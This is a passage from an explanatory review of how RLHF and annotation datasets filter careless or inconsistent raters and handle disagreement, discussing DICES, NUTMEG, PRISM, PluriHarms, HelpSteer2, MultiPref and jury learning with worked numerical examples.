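The removals also narrowed the range of opinion. Fleisig and colleagues measured this partly by entropy, which is high when answers are evenly spread and zero when everyone gives the same one. With two possible answers, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split about 0.47. All three methods generally lowered the average entropy of the answers to each item as they removed more people, and CrowdTruth did so fastest. Removing random clickers would also lower entropy, so the drop doesn't prove that the filters discarded dissenters. But the average answers also moved away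 from those of the raters who had not been flagged. On the survey, the averages changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5 percent of people, and changed more after that. On DICES, CrowdTruth distorted the averages much sooner than the other methods.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend using other evidence alongside the labels, such as how long a rater took or their responses to questions with known answers, like the attention tests Meta used at recruitment. They expect such evidence to work better, but they tested only filters based on the labels. Researchers can also check whether raters give the same label when they see an item twice.

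### Do careless raters click at random?

Fleisig and colleagues found that most of the flagged raters gave answers indistinguishable from everyone else's. A minority stood out because they varied their answers unusually little. The paper concludes that spammers in subjective tasks are often less random than sincere raters, which is the opposite of the assumption behind filters that treat unusual variation as a warning sign.

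On DICES, this conclusion is partly built into the reference labels. Google flagged raters for giving every conversation the same label, so the flagged group is bound to include some whose answers have zero entropy. A rater who clicked at random but worked at a normal speed could have passed Google's checks. The test would then count that rater as genuine, and a filter that caught them would score lower on accuracy. The Mechanical Turk survey offers some independent evidence because its spam labels also drew on manual checks, attention tests and other data, though labelling behaviour was still among the criteria. The cluster of fixed answers is also easier to see on DICES than on the survey. Fleisig and colleagues caution that the spam labels in both datasets may contain mistakes.

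The finding that most flagged raters look ordinary is harder to dismiss, because Google's rules did not produce it. It could mean that hurried raters still give plausible answers, or that some of the raters Google flagged for speed were reading properly.

Simulated raters avoid the problem because the researcher knows who is spamming. Fleisig and colleagues added some who clicked at random and others who always gave the most common answer in the dataset. When the spammers were random, all three methods did better than removing nobody. When the spammers always gave the same answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed in both datasets. MACE identified these spammers perfectly on DICES but failed on the survey, where the most common answer was the same for most questions. Someone who always gave that answer usually matched MACE's estimate of the truth and so looked highly competent.

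Kappa's failure is surprising after the worked example, in which the clicker scored 0. Fleisig and colleagues explain that a person who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often when opinions vary widely. That is true of raw agreement, but kappa is 0 between a constant clicker and anyone whose answers vary, however often they agree. Kappa may have failed partly because a score of 0 stands out only if sincere raters score well above it, and on subjective questions they may not. It may also have failed because the formula divides zero by zero when two people both always click "safe", so their score depends on how the software handles the case. The worked example shows that kappa can be used to identify one clicker among people who mostly agree, but not that it works when there are many clickers or little agreement.

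*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) describes MACE's weakness in nearly the opposite way, saying that MACE covers only spammers with a preferred answer and that random guessing is harder to detect. But the model can also represent random guessing, because ξ can spread a spammer's clicks evenly over the labels, and MACE handled random clickers well in simulations by Fleisig and colleagues. A developer worried about constant answers hardly needs MACE, since a simple count will find everyone who gave the same label 350 times.

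### A separate truth for each group

MACE and simple majority voting both treat each item as having one right answer. If women and men, or older and younger people, consistently judge a kind of joke differently, the smaller group will look less competent. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE to allow for such differences by giving each item i a separate true label, T_ik, for each subpopulation k. In this model, a rater who is trying gives their own group's true label, while a rater who is spamming draws an answer from probabilities specific to that rater, as in MACE.

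If the strict rater in the earlier example belongs to a group that mostly shares her standard, NUTMEG can infer that "unsafe" is the group's label for the 35 disputed conversations and give her a high competence score. If no one else in her group shares it, NUTMEG will score her much as MACE does.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels and how often each rater spammed. They simulated 150 raters, with 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. Each of the 500 items received five labels, with two possible values, and the two groups held opposite views on some items. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE and the other standard methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG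 recovered most of it and stayed about as accurate for the majority.

The simulation favours NUTMEG, because Ivey and colleagues generated data that fit their model's assumptions. Everyone in a group shared one opinion on each item, and the model was given each rater's group. NUTMEG still overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was very rare, so a developer could mistake a few careless ratings for a difference between communities.

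Recovering a small group's views also takes many more labels. With five raters per item and a minority of 20 percent, about a third of the items will have no minority rater, and NUTMEG has to estimate the group's view from other items. In a second simulation, the model needed five labels per item to recover the views of a 30 percent minority with 92 percent accuracy, and would have needed more than 15 for a 10 percent minority. DICES-350 has over 100 labels per conversation, but Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects collect three to five.

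Using real data, Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different groups would rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. Labels from NUTMEG led to better predictions of politeness than labels from MACE, majority voting or the unfiltered data, but the choice made no significant difference for offensiveness. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that people's disagreements about offensiveness had little to do with their demographic group. For instance, some objected to any vulgar word, while others excused an unkind remark as sarcasm.

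A developer could group raters by their answers instead of asking about their age or race. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster the raters who agree most, as measured by kappa, which requires only an anonymous number for each person. They then train a model on each cluster's labels. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, this generally predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling every rater separately. But they scored the predictions against the majority's labels, so the gain doesn't show that the models represent minorities better. The method also has no separate test for carelessness. Raters who share a bad habit, such as choosing "neutral" whenever a text is long, could end up in the same cluster, and the model would learn the habit as a point of view.

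Prejudice poses the same problem for NUTMEG. Suppose a developer groups raters by political outlook, and most members of one group, out of prejudice, rate anti-Black posts like those in the study by Sap and colleagues as not offensive. NUTMEG would infer that this is the group's true label, rate those members as competent, and lower the competence score of any member who flagged the posts. Majority voting across all raters would overrule the group if it were outnumbered, but it would also overrule a minority that recognised an insult everyone else had missed.

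## Dropping inconsistent raters: PRISM and PluriHarms

The filters that researchers tried on DICES compare each rater with other people, so they risk removing lone dissenters. A developer can instead compare each rater's answers with her own earlier ones. A rater with a real preference should give about the same answer when an item is repeated or reworded, even if no one else agrees with her.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI researchers have worked hard on combining people's preferences but have seldom asked whether the recorded answers are preferences at all. They looked in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who contradicted themselves, and estimated what would change if a developer dropped the least consistent ones.

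### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many apparently had no stable view. Survey researchers call an answer a **non-attitude** when the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

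A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. For example, people may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. A rater who has just read about a cyclist's death might care more about the accident figures in the bike-lane responses than she would a week later. Her answer still partly reflects her values, but she may answer differently on another day or if the question is worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably infer a weak preference for A if someone chooses it in three contexts out of four.

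A **measurement artifact** is an answer that reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale or not reading the text. Ghafouri and colleagues would handle each type of answer differently. They would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct preferences, and fix the task or screen the raters where artifacts appear.

The most direct check is to have rater a judge a set X of items twice and count how often the two scores roughly match:

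Temp_a = (1 / |X|) · Σ_x [ |r_a(x, t₁) − r_a(x, t₂)| ≤ τ ]

r_a(x, t₁) and r_a(x, t₂) are rater a's scores for item x at times t₁ and t₂, and the square bracket is 1 if the scores are within τ points of each other and 0 otherwise. A check on wording works the same way, with a reworded item in place of the repeat. If raters choose between two responses, their answers have to be identical to count as consistent, and someone who clicks at random will match half the time.

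Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answers. If a developer repeats 20 choices and requires 14 matches, about 6 percent of random clickers will pass, and about 9 percent of raters who normally repeat themselves 80 percent of the time will fail. The share of items a developer needs to repeat depends on how many each person judges. If the developer repeats 5 percent of the items, a rater who judges 2,000 will supply 100 repeats. Raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset averaged about 65 comparisons, so they would have supplied about three repeats each.

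### Conflicting scores in the two datasets

Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed for this test. In PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), people from varied backgrounds scored chatbot responses. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be for an AI to give a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

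Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. They kept pairs of prompts judged by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt occurs twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

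Both figures include people who may have had good reasons for their scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and in only 44 of those did both responses come from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different responses, that difference may explain why the rater gave different scores.

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues test other similarity cutoffs on a much wider pool of PRISM pairs. At the original cutoff of 0.9, 54.9 percent of the pairs in this pool are inconsistent, and the rate hardly changes at other cutoffs. From their counts, the rate for pairs with a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9 works out to 51.6 percent, slightly lower than for pairs with nearly identical prompts. They take this stability as a sign of robustness, but if the measure captured changes of mind about the same content, the rate should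 fall as the content becomes more alike. A flat rate makes more sense if the scores depended mostly on the responses, which can differ even when the prompts match. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on more than half of her similar pairs also seems to come from the wider pool.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues thought that one prompt was more harmful than the other. For instance, one asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A rater who scores the request for personal details 20 points higher has noticed the difference, yet she counts toward the 35.7 percent. About 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases are of this kind. (The main text and the appendix define a consistent answer on these four pairs differently,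 but only the appendix's definition is compatible with a total of 240.)

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged that both prompts in each pair contained the same request. On these pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown.

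Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to a constructed preference, but ignorance would explain it just as well. Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could take the second prompt for an ordinary engineering question. The average score was also 15 points lower for that version, so the wording affected the whole group, not only a few erratic people. The researchers repeated the wording test in their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

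### Classifying 44 repeats

The 44 PRISM cases with the same prompt, response and model come closest to a true repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues read and categorized each one.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" that offers help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
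| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement that leaders of insurrections are not good people | 63, 85 |

A rater's opinion of a greeting is unlikely to explain scores of 10, 50 and 100. Some other cases are less clear. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to a "you're welcome" reply to a thank-you. The researchers don't mention matching the earlier parts of the conversations, and they describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so the rater may have been scoring two different exchanges.

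We also can't tell from the 44 cases how often people fail a repeat test, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and didn't report how many exact repeats people scored consistently. If all 547 consistent pairs in PRISM were exact repeats, the failure rate would be about 7 percent, and if fewer were, it would be higher.

They report that the type of content strongly predicted the category. All 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, while none of those on subjective or value-laden content were. They present this as evidence that the categories capture meaningful distinctions, but they had used content to assign the categories. A main reason for calling a case a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the material, and the typical profile of a non-attitude included generic content. The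 association therefore mostly reflects how they sorted the cases.

The categories also don't separate people who lack opinions from people who aren't reading. Careless clicking looks like a non-attitude when the rater is judging a greeting, and like a measurement artifact when the response repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures.

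### Dropping the less consistent half

The paper's best-known results concern what happens to the verdicts when a developer drops inconsistent raters. They don't come from a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater a and each theme t with at least five prompts, they calculated

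Inconsistency(a, t) = Var(a's scores in theme t) / E[Var(a's scores on a random set of the same size)]

The random sets come from the rater's own scores. A ratio well below 1 means she scores prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences. A ratio near 1 suggests weak preferences or none.

But the prompts within a theme vary in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from fully benign to unambiguously harmful. A rater who scores an innocent question about self-harm differently from a dangerous one will have a higher ratio than a rater who gives every mention of self-harm the same score.

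The top of the scale creates another problem, because a rater whose scores average 95 has less room to vary than one whose scores average 50. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for only some of this, as an invented example shows. Three people score five prompts about self-harm and five milder prompts on other subjects. The first two, one lenient and one strict, judge the prompts in the same way, except that the strict rater scores each one 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The third rater reacts only to whether a prompt is about self-harm.

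| | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Topic-only rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm prompts | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 |
| Other prompts | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Variance within self-harm | 250 | 80 | 0 |
| Variance across all ten | 917 | 684 | 806 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |

By this measure, the strict rater is more than twice as consistent as the lenient one, but only because the scale stops at 100. The topic-only rater is perfectly consistent but can't tell a dangerous request about self-harm from a harmless one.

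In PluriHarms, raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than raters with above-median ratios, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgments lean toward permissiveness, so giving them equal weight biases the result. The example suggests that part of the link could be mechanical and another part could come from permissive raters making finer distinctions. The appendices don't test either explanation. Their robustness checks vary the similarity cutoff, replace the 15-point threshold with one based on each rater's own spread, and reweight the 44 PRISM cases by rater. These checks concern how common inconsistency is or how large the gaps are, not the link between inconsistency and strictness.

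The headline figures also overstate the filter's effect. According to the abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The claim that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts has a similar problem. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent, but only the 17 changes, or 11.3 percent of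 prompts, come from removing inconsistent raters.

Even 11.3 percent may be high for ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, and aimed to take 64 percent of their prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels. Removing half the raters at random would probably flip some verdicts too, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

They also tested whether demographic, political or psychological traits predicted a rater's inconsistency, and found at most small effects. So this filter might not skew the mix of raters the way Google's removals from DICES did. But a developer who checked only the demographic balance would not notice that the average verdict had become stricter. Nobody has shown that the stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

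### What a consistent rater can get wrong

A proper repeat test would avoid the faults of the inconsistency ratio, but it would still measure only whether people give the same answer twice. A rater who marks a response down because it quotes an immigrant will probably do so again next week, and the shopkeeper who opposes the bike lane will also repeat the same answer. Prejudiced or self-interested people may even be more likely to pass, because they already have a firm opinion, while others have to make one up.

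Some careless raters also pass a consistency check, because someone who always picks the longer response or gives every conversation the same label will answer the same way on every repeat.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each can apply her own meaning consistently. A developer who then trains a separate model for each rater will mistake a vague instruction for a difference in values. Researchers can look for these differences in interpretation by interviewing raters or by testing whether members of different groups interpret the same item differently. Clearer criteria, such as separate scores for accuracy and completeness, would prevent some of them.

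The check also cannot detect a mistake that every rater makes. If no rater knows that the accident figure in the longer bike-lane response is false, they can all prefer that response every time they see it.

The test is likely to wrongly remove some people who are learning or who feel torn. Someone who looks up the accident figure between two sessions and changes her answer has improved her judgment, but the change counts against her, as would a change of opinion after a good discussion. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for a genuine but unsettled preference, as in the case about insurrection, but a consistency score alone can't distinguish it from the other categories. They recommend that someone review flagged raters and items before excluding them.

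### Distortion from shared working conditions

Raters who work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material might all shift their judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this rater-state bias. They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over ones that move on to advice.

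Their model is simple. Suppose raters make a share f of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the probability of preferring response A by δ. If p₀ is the probability without strain, the average in the data is

p = p₀ + f · δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this puts A's reward model score 0.12 above B's. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would reduce the effect of random errors, but it doesn't reduce this shift. The last step of RLHF can then magnify the shift. In theory, the trained chatbot's odds of producing A instead of B grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

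Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the bias harder to measure, but not larger.

Strain like this could escape both kinds of filter. Raters whose judgments shift together still agree with one another, so agreement-based removal won't flag them. If the strain lasts for months, they will also give the same answers when an item is repeated. A repeat test could detect the shift only if raters saw the item under different conditions, such as before and after a period of work on distressing material. Even then, a developer who scored each rater separately might blame individuals for a change the work had caused.

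Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit design, but no data from raters. Their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

Their audit would examine chatbots instead of raters, giving each model 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and others neutral. It would measure how early and how strongly the responses validate the user's feelings. They plan a pilot on three training stages of one openly available model, Tulu 3. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they vary between stages, but it couldn't show that strained raters had caused any difference. Their most direct prediction is that raters favour validating responses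 more as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require individual rating histories that only the developers and their contractors hold.

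## Handling disagreement between raters: HelpSteer2 and MultiPref

Raters who read carefully and answer consistently can still disagree about the same item. When they do, the developer has to decide what a reward model should learn from their conflicting judgments.

Suppose five raters score the longer bike-lane response, B, from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Three like its detail and give it 4, 4 and 3. The other two recognise that its accident figure is false and give it 1 and 0. The developer has four main options.

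| Option | What the reward model learns from | What happens to the two informed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority | "B is helpful" | The other three outvote them |
| Discard the item | Nothing | They disappear, as do the other three |
| Discard outlying ratings | 4, 4, 3 (average 3.7) | They disappear, and the rest look almost unanimous |
| Keep every rating | 4, 4, 3, 1, 0 (average 2.4) | They remain, as two ratings out of five |

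Taking the majority and discarding outliers both favour the larger group, so both would have favoured the informed side if three of the five raters had spotted the false figure. These rules work badly when most raters make the same mistake but well when mistakes are scattered, which may be why the majority choice of three raters in OpenAI's summarization project came closer to the researchers' own choice than a single rater's did.

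### How NVIDIA reduced disagreement in HelpSteer2

NVIDIA discarded outlying ratings and contested items when it built HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) concluded from early trials that agreement between raters was crucial, because noisy ratings could make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score.

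Three people first rated each response. If their helpfulness scores were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated it, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about one in five must have needed the two extra raters. Scale AI also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or people who consistently disagreed with others, which is the kind of filter that other researchers tested on DICES. Finally, NVIDIA dropped a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10 percent of the data. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings they collected.

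Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scores, which penalises a 4-point gap 16 times as heavily as a 1-point gap.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes during collection | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping contested items | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

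Filtering explains only part of the first increase, because NVIDIA also clarified its guidelines along the way, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. The last step selected items based on their helpfulness ratings, so it mainly improved agreement on helpfulness and on correctness, which follows helpfulness very closely in this dataset. Agreement on complexity and verbosity hardly changed.

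In June 2024, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 led RewardBench, a public test of reward models, with a score of 92.0 percent. A smaller one, built on Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for the same model trained on NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer dataset. But HelpSteer had only one rater per response, weaker responses and a narrower range of prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of discarding disagreement. RewardBench also can't show whether a reward model handles contested questions sensibly, because every item has one response marked as better.

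Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

### Why higher agreement doesn't mean better ratings

Agreement usually rises when a developer removes disagreement, even if the ratings are worthless. The kappa that NVIDIA used is

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

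If three people scored every response by rolling a five-sided die marked 0 to 4, the average squared gap between two people's scores would be 4. That is the gap expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. If the developer then dropped every response whose three scores spanned more than 2 points, 65 of the 125 equally likely combinations of scores would remain. The average squared gap would fall to 1.54, while the gap expected by chance, given how often each score now occurs, would be 3.08. Kappa would therefore be 0.5, slightly higher than the HelpSteer2 raters' initial kappa for helpfulness.

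The HelpSteer2 ratings had a kappa well above 0 before any filtering, which suggests they weren't random. The last step also removed far less data than the 48 percent lost in the example. But the rise in kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 isn't evidence that the remaining ratings are more accurate.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) saw the same effect with real raters in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, with two people per pair. Each person did the task twice, once scoring the responses separately and once comparing them. In the comparisons, dropping the pairs on which the two raters differed most raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 without changing any answers.

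Raters' comparisons can also be checked against their own separate scores, which doesn't depend on agreement between raters. If the filter had left sounder judgments, the two should have matched much better afterward, but the match improved only from 0.54 to 0.59. The pairs contested in each format were also mostly different, with an overlap of about a quarter. A developer who removes contested items may therefore be removing some that raters would have agreed on if the question had been worded differently.

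NVIDIA's agreement checks would also miss an error that every rater makes. If all five raters believed the false accident figure, for example, there would be no disagreement to detect.

### Causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref

Datasets like HelpSteer2 originally came with one combined label per item, so outsiders couldn't see where raters disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual ratings for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The HelpSteer2 ratings include the contested items that NVIDIA had dropped. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better.

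Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The team developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers tested the list on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

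| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
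| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

"Diverging Preferences" concludes that most disagreement between raters reflects individual preferences, not mistakes, and that more than 75 percent of it involves things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This is a serious problem for discarding dissent as noise, because a student who wants a two-line answer and one who wants a full explanation may both be judging well.

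However, the researchers classified differences between the responses and couldn't observe why a rater preferred one. Length, the most common cause on their list, is also the shortcut that tired raters take. If one rater chose the longer bike-lane response because she valued the detail and another chose it because she had stopped reading, both choices would be classified under "length". The list has no category for prejudice or self-interest. A rater who marks a response down for quoting an immigrant can usually conceal that reason by pointing to some other difference between the texts.

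Errors are the clearest case for keeping minority votes. Zhang and colleagues point out that mistakes can be hard to spot and that raters weigh them differently. When only one of four raters notices a mistake, the majority vote records the judgment of the three who missed it. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they coded the same pairs (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59).

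### What reward models learn from contested pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model should ideally learn a 75 percent probability that a rater prefers A from a three-to-one vote for A, and a 50 percent probability from a two-to-two vote. If the developer keeps only the majority choice before training, the three-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every rater's label, and tested them on pairs the models had not seen. The table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it favoured.

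| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The reward models were about as confident when raters had split as when they had agreed. RLHF would therefore push a chatbot toward one side of a contested question about as hard as toward an answer that everybody likes. Training on all the labels made the models less confident in general, but it didn't teach them which pairs were contested. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so a small gap between two scores could mean either that people find the responses equally good or that they disagree strongly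 about which is better.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of opinion. Each response gets an average reward, μ, and a spread, σ, which is larger when people disagree about it. The difference between two responses then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that raters tend to score similar responses alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and anything beyond that as a preference for one side. Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 84 percent of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If it is 2, the model predicts 60 percent for A and 23 percent for B. A standard reward model could give both pairs the same gap.

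The new models predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the standard ones and were better at identifying contested pairs. Given one contested and one agreed pair, they ranked the contested pair as more divisive 62 percent of the time in MultiPref and 58 percent in HelpSteer2. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the standard models did slightly worse than that. A variant of the new models that predicted the full spread of scores reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. That is still weak, and a developer who used these predictions to choose items for special treatment would miss many contested ones.

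Language models used as judges in evaluations had the same problem. In MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74 percent of pairs where raters diverged and 73 percent of pairs where they agreed. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge usually favoured the one that complied. The researchers suggest removing such prompts from general benchmarks, or scoring them separately, so that a chatbot doesn't lose points for a cautious policy that many people would support.

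### Choosing a jury

Even after a developer keeps the full range of ratings, someone has to decide how the chatbot should use them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes one possibility, a model that gives each answer about as often as a given population does. This might suit a question of taste, but if 60 percent of people believed the false accident figure, the chatbot would repeat it in about 60 percent of its answers.

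Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose whose votes count. A model first learns to predict how each person in a dataset would judge a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance by deciding how many seats go to women or Black raters. The system fills the seats with people from the dataset who fit the description, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

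The makeup of a jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80 percent of Black raters and 40 percent of white raters consider a post offensive. A jury of two Black and ten white members would cast an average of 5.6 votes for "offensive" and let the post through. With six Black and six white members, the average would be 7.2 votes and the jury would flag it. NUTMEG also keeps different groups' opinions separate, but it doesn't determine which group should prevail.

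One objection is that this method preserves ignorance and prejudice along with sincere disagreement. A model that accurately predicts a prejudiced rater will reproduce the prejudice whenever that rater is on the jury. If most people in every group believe the false accident figure, so will most juries, unless the developer reserves seats for people who know about traffic.

A defender of explicit juries can reply that the developer at least has to make a visible choice. In majority voting, the jury is whoever signed up for the work, and nobody had to choose or defend its composition. With an explicit jury, a critic can object to the composition, propose another and check whether the verdict changes.

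The reply is convincing only if the developer publishes the jury's composition and fixes it in advance. Otherwise the developer can try several juries and keep the one that gives the answer it prefers, which is the circularity Rawls wanted to avoid. Assigning seats by demographic group may also fail to capture the disagreement that matters, as it probably would have for the offensiveness ratings that Ivey and colleagues examined.

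### Effects on trained chatbots

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment on toxicity, that how a developer treats split votes can change the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 items, and they disagreed on roughly 85 percent of them. The researchers handled the disagreement in five ways and trained seven language models on each version of the data, using direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model.

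| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

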